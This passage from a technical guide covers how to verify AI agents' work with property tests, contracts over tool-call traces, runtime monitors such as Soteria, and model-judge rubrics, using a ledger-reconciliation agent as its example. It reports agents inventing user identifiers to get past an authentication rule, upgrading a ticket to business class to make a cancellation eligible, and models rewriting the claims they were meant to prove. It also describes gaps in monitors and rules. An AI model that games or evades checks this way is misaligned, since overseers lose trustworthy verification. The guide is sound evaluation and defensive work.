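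This was one small program, and Hughes wrote both the properties and the bugs, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to other work. The reason for the gap should still apply, so it is better to compare the whole result when possible. Metamorphic properties are a good alternative when a model would take a lot of work to build, or would be so similar to the program that it would contain the same errors, but they take more writing. Hughes needed 16 of them, compared with five model-based ones.

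### How a property test passes vacuously

Hughes's metamorphic rule is more complicated because it has a special case for equal keys. Adding a precondition that discards any input with two equal keys simplifies the rule, but leaves untested whether a later value replaces an earlier one. The simplified rule caught the bug in one of the eight buggy programs, while the full rule caught it in three.

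Discarding test cases can hide a whole class of faults. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that sends generated queries to the database PostgreSQL and discards any that the server rejects. The test caught two of the server's functions giving inconsistent answers, but it can never catch the server rejecting a valid query, because it discards every rejected query. Similarly, if a ledger test discarded runs without a readable output file, an agent that wrote no file would never fail it.

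Even without a precondition, the generator may rarely produce the cases that matter. Hughes's postcondition for insertion looks up a random key in a random tree. In a million generated cases, the key was absent from the tree 79.2% of the time. The lookup then usually found nothing before or after the insertion, so most of the tests confirmed only that inserting one key doesn't also insert an unrelated one. Hughes changed the generator to draw keys from a smaller range, and the share of absent keys fell to 44.6%.

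A generator can also exclude the inputs that expose a bug. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 16 programs with known bugs. One program gave wrong answers when a number n was zero or negative. Every property test the model wrote for it generated only values of 1 or more, so running the tests more times could not have found the bug. The model's ordinary tests caught it because they included 0 and −1.

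Experienced developers find generators difficult too. In *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) interviewed developers at the trading firm Jane Street, most of whom were comfortable with the method. The developers still struggled to produce inputs they were convinced would exercise the rule, and complained of little feedback on whether their tests were effective.

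### Labels, minimum shares and constructed cases

The simplest way to get that feedback is to label the generated inputs and count the labels. Hughes found the 79.2% figure by labelling each case "present" or "absent".

The tester can then require a minimum share for each label. QuickCheck, the tool Hughes uses, supports this. An example in its code on Hackage, an archive of Haskell packages, requires at least 5% of the generated integers to be positive. In metamon, another testing library, a property fails if too few inputs carry the label, even if every individual run passed. QuickCheck also has separate results for "gave up" and "insufficient coverage", so a run that tested too little does not count as a success. These results are much like the third verdict Jeon added to the release gate.

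Coverage here means the share of inputs of a certain kind. It can also mean the share of the program's code that the tests run, but that is a weaker guide. *Etna* (2026) cites evidence that running more of the code does not always find more bugs, so its platform for comparing generators relies on planted bugs instead.

Some cases are so rare that raising a minimum share won't help, so the generator has to build them directly. Hughes wanted to test that inserting the same key into two trees with equal contents leaves their contents equal. Two random trees almost never have equal contents, so a precondition would discard nearly every pair. Hughes's generator makes one list of keys, shuffles a copy and builds a tree from each. Neither version of this rule failed on any of the eight buggy programs, but the matching rules for deletion and merging, which also use constructed pairs, each failed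 on three.

### Where the expected answer comes from

A property can run on good inputs and still be unable to fail. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this in tests for an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval circuit whose width should be twice their turning radius. One test compared the measured width with the expected width, allowing a 6% difference. But it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turning-radius function with the simulated aircraft's speed.

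Canedo then planted a fault that lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots. The circuit became 24% narrower, but the test still passed because the expected width had shrunk by the same amount. No generated input could have exposed the fault. When Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 faults planted in that part of the simulator.

This is close to self-attestation, since the program under test supplies part of the value that decides the result. The two widths being compared move together, but standard vacuity checks don't catch this because replacing either width with something else changes the verdict. Across the whole study, the property tests caught only 3 of 366 planted faults that the hand-written tests had missed. These findings come from one system with one author, so they are better evidence of how the fault works than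 of how common it is.

Models that write tests by reading existing code risk a similar mistake. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) studied ordinary tests, not property-based ones, for three Python libraries with planted faults. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the model-written tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would reject a fix.

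### Properties for the ledger

The ledger task needs a generator whose right answer is known independently of the agent. It can start from the answer and work backwards:

1. Generate invoices and bank statements, and derive a correct ledger from them.
2. Save that clean ledger where the agent cannot read or change it.
3. Copy it, plant errors in the copy and record each one.
4. Give the agent the altered copy with the invoices and bank statements.

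The number of errors should vary across ledgers. If every ledger had 12, an agent could learn to make 12 changes. A few ledgers should have no errors, to catch an agent that changes correct entries.

Four properties cover most of what code can decide about the corrected ledger:

- Validity: debits equal credits, and every transaction has a category and a unique identifier.
- Postcondition: every entry with a planted error is still present and now agrees with its invoice, and exactly one copy of each duplicated transaction remains.
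- Metamorphic: if the same transactions arrive in a different order, the agent makes the same corrections.
- Model-based: the corrected ledger has the same contents as the clean one.

Like the sorted list in Hughes's tests, the clean ledger allows a complete comparison, though it is not really a model of how to reconcile a ledger.

As with Hughes's trees, the difficulty with the metamorphic property is deciding which results count as the same. The comparison should use transaction identifiers instead of row numbers, because the rows have moved. If invoice 311 appears twice, the agent may remove one copy in the first run and the other in the second. Unless the task specifies which copy to keep, both results are correct and the property should treat them as equal.

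Two of these properties are easy to satisfy vacuously. An empty ledger passes the validity property, and an agent that never corrects anything passes the metamorphic one, because it makes no corrections whatever the input order. The model-based property catches both, as long as the generator planted at least one error.

The other three properties are still useful alongside the model-based property, even though a ledger identical to the clean one also satisfies the validity property and the postcondition. When the model-based property fails, the tester learns only that something differs, and the narrower properties help to locate the fault. The bigger limitation is that a company's real ledger has no clean copy. Validity and metamorphic properties still work there because neither requires the right answer. An accountant could shuffle the real ledger, run the agent on both versions and look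 closely at any transaction that the agent treated differently.

Rewording the task is another way to make a related pair. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) tests whether agents' reasoning stays stable when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. For such pairs, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system instead of the agent's text or intermediate steps. This comparison suits the ledger because an agent may correct the same 12 entries in a different order and describe the corrections in different words.

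The generator also needs a minimum share of ledgers for each kind of error. A tester might require at least a fifth of the ledgers to contain a duplicate and at least a tenth to contain two errors that cancel out. Planting errors at random would almost never produce a cancelling pair, so the generator should create one deliberately, for example by adding $90 to one payment and subtracting $90 from another.

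### Testing the agent or testing its program

How many ledgers to generate depends on what the test runs. If the agent reconciles each ledger itself, every trial is a full agent run, which is slow and expensive. If the agent writes a reconciliation program, the tester can run that program on thousands of ledgers at almost no cost. In their experiment, Naziri and colleagues had a model write tests only once, because it cost about $2.20 per session and about $1,300 in total for the two test-writing tools they compared. They then reran the finished tests with new random inputs, since that used only machine time.

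Suppose a fault appears only when the last row of the ledger contains an error. With 12 errors placed at random among 400 rows, the last row contains one in 3% of ledgers. If a fault appears in a share p of trials, the chance of missing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a program tested on 100 ledgers, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. For an agent tested on 20 ledgers, it is about 54%. A single ledger is enough if the generator always places an error in the last row and the fault then appears every time.

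Even a small sample of inputs may expose many faults. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) planted small faults in programs and counted how many the property tests detected as the number of inputs grew. The first 20 inputs exposed 76% of the faults that the tests eventually detected. An agent may need more trials because it can respond differently to the same input, which ordinary programs like these usually don't.

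An agent can give different answers to the same ledger, which makes the metamorphic property harder to test. If an agent's corrections differ after a shuffle, the cause may be the new order or the agent's ordinary variation between runs. The tester also has to run the unshuffled ledger several times and measure how often those runs agree with each other. If repeated runs agree 90% of the time and shuffled runs also agree 90% of the time, there is no sign that order matters. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes this general approach, combining metamorphic relations for agents' traces with statistical baselines.

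Shrinking also takes many agent runs. To shrink a failing ledger of 400 transactions, the tool must run the agent on smaller and smaller ledgers and see whether it still fails. Even if the tool could remove half the ledger at every step, it would need six runs to get down to about six transactions, and more if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. The shrinker must also remove each transaction's invoice with it, or the smaller ledger will contain an unmatched invoice that nobody planted. Hughes had the same trouble with trees when the default shrinker changed one key without regard to the others and produced trees that were out of order.

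The agent might write a program that passes every property, then edit the company's ledger by hand instead of running the program, so the checks on the delivered ledger are still necessary.

### How well models write properties

The broadest evidence comes from Naziri and colleagues, who asked a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 to test ten widely used programs, including databases, compilers and the machine-learning library PyTorch. The agent read the documentation and code, wrote properties and generators, ran them and revised those that seemed to raise false alarms. The team filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated existing reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, and the rest are awaiting a reply.

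Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. In the other 156, the program ran normally but gave a wrong result, which a test can detect only if it contains a rule about the correct result. So current models can write properties that find real faults in mature software.

However, the low rejection rate came after another model had discarded likely false alarms and the researchers had read every candidate before reporting it. Of 30 unfiltered failures they examined from an earlier stage, only 9 were real. Anyone who used such tests directly as acceptance criteria would have to expect many false rejects. The proportion of real failures might be higher on an agent's fresh work, which probably contains more bugs than PostgreSQL does, but the mistaken properties would still reject correct work. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) gives a typical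 example, in which a model wrote a rule that holds for undirected graphs but tested it on directed graphs too.

Revising a property to stop false alarms can also make it vacuous. In one session that Naziri and colleagues ran, the agent found and reported that a PyTorch function failed when given no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated that input. Someone who kept only the test would see it pass and not learn about the failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record which inputs they exclude.

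*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find 365 bugs planted in Python libraries, chosen so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. The models had to work out from the documentation which inputs to generate. When told to write property-based tests, they found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. With a more open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 stopped after exposing a single bug. Its improvement came almost entirely from being told to use a property-testing tool and to cover the whole documented specification, so a request for properties should probably include both instructions.

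Trivial properties are harder to spot than missing ones. Wahid, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts*, used older models to write properties for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. One property was meant to test a function that reverses the bytes of a number. It called the function twice on the same input and required the results to match. Apart from a separate rule for zero, the property would pass for nearly any function that gives consistent answers, including one that doesn't reverse the bytes.

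The researchers counted this among the sound properties. The test set containing it detected 69.7% of the faults planted in that contract, close to the 74.8% for human-written tests. A test set can therefore score well even if it includes a property that contributes nothing, so each property needs at least one faulty program that it alone must reject.

Human-written tests also miss most planted faults on average. Across all the contracts, they detected an average of 31.7%, ranging from zero on some contracts to 80.6% on another. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 26.0%, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the models failed to produce usable tests for some contracts.

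Property tests also work best alongside ordinary examples. In the 16 programs that Tanaka and colleagues studied, each method caught 11 of the bugs, and together they caught 13. Ravi and Coblenz compared the methods in 40 Python projects. According to Canedo, unit tests (which check specific examples) found 1,365 of the 1,610 detected faults, while property tests found 467. A single property test was about 50 times as effective as a single unit test, but the two methods mostly found different faults. This suggests that the ledger's tests should include a few fixed cases that have caused trouble before, such as invoice 311, rather than relying on the generator to reproduce them.

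### What properties cannot cover

A property needs a rule that code can evaluate. Code can confirm that an explanation names transaction 118, invoice 118 and the old and new amounts, but it can't easily decide whether the explanation is useful. "Changed transaction 118 from $540 to $450 to match invoice 118" contains all the required facts, but an accountant may also need to know that someone swapped two digits and that the same clerk entered six other invoices that day. Comparing explanations across shuffled ledgers doesn't help much, because an agent can give the same unhelpful explanation every time.

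Other properties are easy to state but hard to observe. Naziri and colleagues had this problem with cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Its manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but its output doesn't show how it interpreted a given line. The agent's test wrote 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then added the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as another setting. Few tasks allow such a workaround. In the ledger task, a correct amount looks the same whether the agent read it from the invoice or guessed it, so a property that examines only the finished ledger can't distinguish the two.

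## Writing contracts over an agent's actions

The trace, unlike the finished ledger, shows whether the agent opened an invoice before correcting an entry. Contracts are a way to write criteria about such actions.

The idea comes from ordinary programming. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the Eiffel programming language in the 1980s, called it design by contract. A precondition must hold before an operation runs, a postcondition must hold when it finishes, and an invariant must hold before and after every operation. Suppose the ledger agent changes entries with a tool called `post_correction`. Its contract could be:

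- Precondition: the transaction exists, and the new amount is positive.
- Postcondition: the entry has the new values, and every other entry is unchanged.
- Invariant: the invoices and bank statements match the copy saved before the run.

"Debits equal credits" belongs in a check at the end of the run. It would be a poor invariant here, because the planted errors may unbalance the ledger from the start.

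In Meyer's scheme, the caller must meet the precondition and the operation must deliver the postcondition. This helps assign blame when an agent calls a tool. If the agent tries to correct a transaction that doesn't exist, it is at fault. If the tool accepts a valid request and then changes the wrong entry, either the tool is faulty or the contract describes it wrongly.

### Rules over a trace

Conditions on single calls can't express order, such as "open the invoice before changing the entry". He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, therefore add rules over the whole trace. Their system, Soteria, checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules. One of their examples concerns an airline agent, which must look up a reservation before cancelling it:

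∀c₁: Cancel(x). ∃c₂: Lookup(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x′ = x

For every call c₁ that cancels a reservation x, there must be an earlier call c₂ (written c₂ ≺ c₁) that looked up a reservation x′, and x′ must be the same reservation as x. An agent meets the rule if it looks up RES123 and then cancels it, but breaks the rule if it looks up only RES456 before cancelling RES123.

An agent that never cancels anything also meets the rule, because "for every cancellation" then covers no calls. He and colleagues list 98 rules for their experiments, and every one begins with "for every call" of some kind, so an agent that makes no calls satisfies them all. To avoid rewarding such an agent, they count a task as a success only if the agent also completed it.

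An agent can also satisfy the rule by looking up a reservation and ignoring the result. For refunds, He and colleagues give a stricter example, in which the amount must depend on data that the lookup returned. This rules out an invented amount, but not one that the agent calculated incorrectly from the right data.

### Finding the parts that make no difference

The ledger needs a similar rule: the agent posts no correction without first looking up the bank record for that transaction. For every call c in the trace:

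Posts(c) ⇒ LookedUp(c)

Posts(c) is true if the call posts a correction. LookedUp(c) is true if an earlier call looked up the bank record for the same transaction.

To find out whether a rule passed vacuously, an engineer can replace one part of it and test it again. In the definition that Gurfinkel and Chechik start from, a part is irrelevant if replacing it with any other formula would leave the verdict unchanged. Nobody can try every formula, but if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the rule hardest to satisfy. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, give the rule for choosing it, which depends on how many negations the part sits under. The whole procedure is:

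1. Confirm that the original rule passes on the trace.
2. Choose one part of the rule.
3. Count the negations it sits under. "A ⇒ B" means "not A, or B", so A is under one negation and B is under none.
4. Replace the part with "true" if the count is odd and with "false" if it is even.
5. Test the changed rule on the same trace.
6. If it still passes, flag the part, because no replacement could have changed the verdict.

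LookedUp(c) is under no negations, so the engineer replaces it with "false". The changed rule, Posts(c) ⇒ false, forbids all corrections.

| What the agent did | Original rule | Changed rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted no corrections | Passes | Passes | The lookup requirement had no effect |
| Looked up 118, then corrected 118 | Passes | Fails | The lookup requirement mattered |
| Corrected 118 without a lookup | Fails | Not needed | The agent broke the rule |

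The run in the middle row is a witness, a run in which the rule's condition arose and the agent followed the rule. The test finds witnesses automatically, because the agent must have posted a correction in any run that fails the changed rule, and if that run also passes the original rule, the agent must have looked up the record first.

Model checkers usually produce a counterexample when a property fails, but *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out that most offer no witness when it passes. An acceptance process for agents can require one. The check could record "12 corrections, 12 with an earlier lookup" and identify the calls, instead of recording only "pass". If there were no corrections, it should record "not triggered".

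A witness doesn't show that the rule would catch a violation. Suppose the rule doesn't require the lookup and the correction to concern the same transaction. The run that looks up 118 and then corrects 118 would still be a witness, but a single lookup would also permit any number of unrelated corrections. The rule therefore also needs a near miss that it must reject, such as a run that looks up 118 and corrects 119. One of the retail rules that He and colleagues list has the same kind of omission. It requires an agent to look up product details before exchanging an item, but a lookup of any product satisfies it.

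Some faults can be found before any agent runs. Fisman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts in this way leaves an equivalent specification. In one of their examples, a system must eventually grant a request if it is busy and also if it is not, so the "busy" condition makes no difference. In the ledger task, one clause might require a bank lookup for corrections above $500, and another might require it for corrections of $500 or less. The author probably meant the clauses to differ, and a program can find the fault by comparing the formulas.

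### Warnings that do not matter

Replacing parts can also flag sound rules. Soteria's airline policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, or the airline cancelled the flight, or the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. If an insured customer cancels an economy ticket a week after booking, the rule passes because of the insurance. Replacing any of the other three conditions with "false" doesn't change the result, so the method flags all three, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

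This happens on any single run. Fisman and colleagues note that a system with only one possible course of events can satisfy "p or q" only vacuously, because whichever part holds makes the other unnecessary. They set such systems aside as uninteresting for chip design, but an agent's trace is one course of events. It therefore makes more sense to apply the method to a set of test runs and flag a part only if it never matters in any run. The set should include a test customer for each ground for cancelling, such as one who has only insurance and another who has only a recent booking.

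Hardware engineers have raised a similar objection. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) cites studies reporting that engineers do not consider every detected vacuity a problem. Some definitions of vacuity are also slow to compute, so an engineer may wait a long time for a result of no interest. This is less encouraging than IBM's earlier report that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem.

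Ben-David and colleagues respond with a narrower definition, temporal antecedent failure. It extends antecedent failure, where the "if" part of a rule never holds, to conditions that unfold over time. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a fault in the model, the property or the assumptions about the environment, and detecting it adds almost no running time. A check based on this definition would flag a cancellation rule tested without any cancellations, but probably not the unused grounds for cancellation.

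The narrower definition seems a better default for agents, though the claim that vacuity under this definition always indicates a problem probably doesn't carry over to single runs. A model checker explores every state that a design can reach, so if it never finds a request, something is usually wrong. But an airline agent may go all day without a valid reason to cancel anything. "Not triggered" is therefore a normal result for one run, but if every run in a test set gives that result, the test set is defective.

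### Four ways a contract can be empty

A condition may never arise because the test cases leave it out. If a rule requires the agent to record the exchange rate for foreign payments, a ledger entirely in dollars can't test it. The author can fix this by adding a foreign payment to a test ledger and requiring a witness, meaning a case in which the condition arises. If the company never makes foreign payments, the author can delete the rule.

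The condition may also never arise because the rule covers only one of the tools that can make the change. If the bank-lookup rule refers only to `post_correction`, but the agent can also edit the ledger file directly, the agent could change all 12 entries without triggering the rule. The check can instead compare the final ledger with the saved copy and require an earlier lookup for every entry that changed, whichever tool the agent used.

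Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose the contract used to prove a reconciliation program correct assumes that each invoice number appears in exactly one transaction, but elsewhere assumes that invoice 311 appears in two. No ledger satisfies both assumptions, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover would accept any claim about the program's output, even that it deletes every transaction. A monitor that checked these assumptions during a run would reject every ledger, so someone would soon notice.

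The fix is to find one concrete input that meets every assumption. The planted ledger is a natural choice, and here it would break the rule about unique invoice numbers. Soteria runs a related check on the agent's plans, rejecting any plan with a step that no possible values could reach.

A postcondition can also be too weak to exclude wrong results. "After the correction, the entry has an amount" would pass for almost any amount. Soteria's compensation rules contain a less obvious example. The airline's policy gives $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. But one rule accepts either amount, and another requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay without breaking either rule. To find such gaps, the contract's author should list plausible wrong results, including an amount that is correct only in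 a different situation, and tighten the condition until it rejects them all.

Finally, a contract may contain only safety rules, which forbid bad events, and no liveness rules, which require something to happen eventually. Soteria has a few liveness rules, such as one that requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. But they apply only to agents that have written something, so an agent that writes nothing satisfies them. An airline agent that immediately transferred every customer to a human would also satisfy all 24 airline rules, because the rules about transfers apply only if the agent has already looked something up.

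The repair is to impose a duty that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to do. For the test ledger, this can be an existence obligation on the 12 corrections. For a real ledger, where nobody knows the number of errors, the rule can range over the saved list of transactions:

∀t ∈ saved ledger. ∃c: OpenInvoice(t)

The rule requires the agent to open each of the 400 invoices on a saved list that it can't change, so an agent that does nothing breaks the rule 400 times. An agent could still open every invoice and ignore the contents, so this rule should supplement the checks on the result.

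### How faithful model-written contracts are

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so people might have a language model write them. The best evidence on how well models do this comes from contracts for programs, which researchers can test against known right and wrong outputs.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked agents to turn 581 programming problems into preconditions and postconditions. They tested each contract with four kinds of case:

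- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept
- incorrect outputs, which it should reject

Many of the cases came from Codeforces, a competition site where people try to break each other's programs. In a simplified example, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty contract accepts any position where the number appears, so it passes a program that returns the last position.

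Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a contract that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only the cases that a contract should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose to 76.6%. Nearly a fifth of its contracts therefore accepted all the good cases but also some bad ones.

Writing a contract seems to be a different skill from solving the problem. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to write ordinary programs for 187 problems for which it had written a faulty contract, and it solved 153.

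Asking a model to review the contracts doesn't catch all the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own incorrect contracts, it passed 49, or about 26%. Agarwal and colleagues had a test case that exposed the error in each of the 49. A model judge may be useful as a first filter, but known good and bad cases are a better basis for accepting a contract.

Models can also copy errors from the work they are supposed to check. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models written requirements paired with C programs, including 903 faulty ones. A faithful contract should make verification fail for a faulty program, but each model produced a contract classified as faithful for only about a quarter of them.

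Most of the unfaithful contracts were malformed, wrong in some other way or too complex to classify, but 185 across the three models let a faulty program pass. Wang and colleagues classified 111 of these as misled, meaning that the contract described what the faulty program did instead of what the requirement specified. The other 74 were too weak to expose the fault. Misled contracts far outnumbered weak ones for GPT-5.5 (27 to 6), but only slightly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (36 to 33).

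These classifications are approximate because the automatic procedure that produced them agreed only moderately with human reviewers and could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's contracts. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the figure of one quarter probably understates what these models can do. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning improved specification writing for every model tested with and without it.

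Still, one example from Wang and colleagues shows why a model might copy the code. The task was to count the cells in a growing diamond shape, which the requirement defined step by step. Given the requirement and a correct program, GPT-5.5 wrote a step-by-step definition that the prover couldn't connect to the program's formula. Given only the program, it copied the formula into the contract, and the proof succeeded at once. Such a contract is easy to prove, but the proof shows only that the code does what it does. Canedo's test of the flight simulator failed for much the same reason.

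Wang and colleagues had the model work out the contract from the requirement before it saw the code, which on its own made almost no difference. When they added several rounds of revision based on feedback from the verifier and a model judge, the success rate on faulty programs rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after the revisions, perhaps because repeated failures led it to describe the faulty code.

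A model may even change the claim it has to prove. Xu and colleagues gave models C programs with a stated claim and asked them to add the conditions needed to prove it. In one case, the claim was that every element of an array was zero, and the model rewrote it to allow some elements to be one. Other models altered the program. Excluding answers that changed the code or the claim lowered measured accuracy by about a fifth. This is another reason to keep checks where the agent can't edit them.

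### Enforcing a contract during the run

A contract can do more than judge a finished trace. Soteria also uses its rules to stop violations before they happen:

1. The agent writes a plan, and a prover checks whether any path through it would break a rule. If so, the agent revises the plan, up to a set number of times.
2. Before each tool call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and tests the rules. If the call would break one, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent why.
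3. After the call, the monitor checks the tool's postcondition. If this fails, the run stops, because the contract no longer describes the tool correctly.
4. At the end, the monitor checks for outstanding duties, such as a file that the agent wrote but never read back.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Agents using it broke none of the rules. With the other methods, at most 93% of tasks were free of violations. Soteria also had the highest rate of tasks completed without a violation for every model and benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, the rate was 88%, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

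The absence of violations is limited evidence of compliance, because the same rules were used to block calls and to judge whether runs complied. He et al. also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative, but they vary. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer chances to revise the plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks and a competing monitor, AgentSpec, averaged 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

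Enforcement can also reduce how much work an agent completes. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files and other tools, Claude Opus 4.6 without enforcement completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Whether this is an improvement depends on the rules. They rightly exclude a completed task if the agent skipped an important check, but they lose a good result if it merely didn't reread a file that was already correct.

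*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a much worse outcome in a single study of customer service agents. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication rule. The survey rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low. In the tests by He and colleagues, monitors without plans usually did much better on airline and retail tasks, but on Toolathlon between 0% and 9.3% of tasks were completed without a violation.

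Giving the agent an acceptable way to continue seems to help. After blocking a call, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan. Agent-C, another system covered by Dantas and colleagues, steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is still generating the call. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### What the rules leave out

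Formalising the policies for each of Soteria's benchmarks took a few hours, including checking that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formula. But a formula over tool calls can cover only what is visible in those calls, and only the loopholes its author anticipated.

In one airline task, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that wasn't eligible. An agent running without Soteria upgraded it to business class, which made it eligible, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit because the reservation ended up cancelled. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, and note that the agent also skipped the required check for flights already flown. But none of their 24 rules seems to forbid the upgrade itself. An agent would apparently comply with them all if it upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again, confirmed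 that no flights had been flown and then cancelled. Whoever writes the rules could add one against cancelling soon after an upgrade, but it would also block a customer who upgraded for ordinary reasons and then fell ill.

The bank-lookup rule for the ledger has a similar problem. A bank statement can help an agent correct a wrong amount, but it rarely shows whether a payment belongs under wages or travel. An agent correcting a category would still have to look up the bank record, and the trace would look the same as if the agent had used the record to make the correction. Limiting the rule to amounts and dates avoids the pointless lookups, but the rule's author has to know which evidence matters for each kind of error. In more open-ended work, such as investigating why a company's costs rose, it may be that nobody knows this in advance.

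Contracts constrain the written explanations even less. Soteria's email rules require a non-empty subject and body, and a recipient address containing "@". A similar rule for the ledger would accept a single full stop as an explanation.

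## Writing rubrics for model judges

Properties and contracts can't be used to check whether the reason given for a correction is right. A model judge, a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion, can at least read the reason and compare it with the records. It usually works from a rubric, a list of items that it marks one at a time.

### Scoring one explanation

Each item has a weight. Positive items describe what the explanation should contain, and negative items describe faults. A common way to combine them is:

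S = max(0, Σ wᵢvᵢ / W)

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and vᵢ is 1 if the item describes the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. W is the sum of the positive weights only, so an explanation with every wanted feature and no faults scores 1.

In the planted ledger, transaction 118 should be $450, but a clerk swapped two digits and entered $540. Suppose the agent explains its correction like this:

"I changed transaction 118 from $540 to $450 to match invoice 118. The supplier had granted a $90 discount. The bank statement also shows a payment of $450. The change lowers recorded costs by $90. The same clerk entered six other invoices that day, so those are worth checking too."

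Code has already checked the transaction, the document and the two amounts, so the rubric leaves them out.

| Item | Weight | v | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the clerk swapped two digits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that the bank statement shows a payment of $450 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Says how the correction changes total costs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Says which other entries need checking | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Makes a false statement about the records | −1 | 1 | −1 |
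| Contains a sentence that would fit any correction | −1 | 0 | 0 |

W is 10, so the score is 6/10, or 0.6. If the pass mark is 0.6, the explanation passes even though the agent invented the discount and never gave the real reason.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. An explanation that misses only item i scores 1 − wᵢ/W, so with a pass mark of τ it still passes whenever wᵢ/W ≤ 1 − τ. Here the real reason would need more than 4 of the 10 points for its omission alone to fail an explanation, and at most two items can have that much weight. A bigger penalty for false statements would catch the invented discount, but an explanation that left out the discount and gave no reason would still pass with 0.7.

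The solution is to make the reason a mandatory item, which works like a hard gate. The work then passes only if the judge marks every mandatory item as met and the score reaches the pass mark. A rubric can also make a fault disqualifying, so that a single false statement about the records fails the explanation whatever its score.

Mandatory items should be few, because judges make mistakes. Suppose a submission contains twelve explanations, each with two mandatory items, and the judge wrongly fails a good explanation on 3% of items. If the errors are independent, the judge will wrongly fail at least one of the 24 items in about 52% of perfect submissions. These failures, like unexpected changes to the ledger, are better sent to a person.

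### Rules for writing items

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every item to be atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping. An atomic item makes one requirement, so the judge never has to decide how to mark an explanation that meets half of it. A self-contained item states the facts needed to mark it, such as the swapped digits, so the judge doesn't have to work them out. If items overlap, an agent can earn credit twice for the same thing. For example, Shi and colleagues found a task that scored the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides.

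An item should also accept every correct answer. "Uses the word 'transposition'" would fail an accountant who wrote that someone had swapped the 4 and the 5.

The judge should have to quote the passage in the explanation that meets each positive item, so that a program can confirm the quoted words occur there. This requirement works as an existence obligation because an empty explanation contains nothing to quote. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set by students, similarly instructs its judge to justify every score in one sentence with specific evidence from the submission.

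A quotation from the agent's explanation proves only that the agent wrote those words, so when an item concerns a fact, the judge should also quote the record that supports it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that on programming problems, judges taking shortcuts accounted for 92–100% of the wrongly accepted answers for two of the three pairs of models tested. Most often, the judge restated the other model's claims as if that verified them. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges working without the source text wrongly accepted 44 of 190 scientific claims. Checking the accepted claims against the full abstracts reduced the number to 2.

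A rubric also needs items that penalize content an answer shouldn't contain. Yang and colleagues give the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full marks under a rubric that checks only for the capital. Padding needs its own item because a long explanation can contain every required fact and still waste the reader's time.

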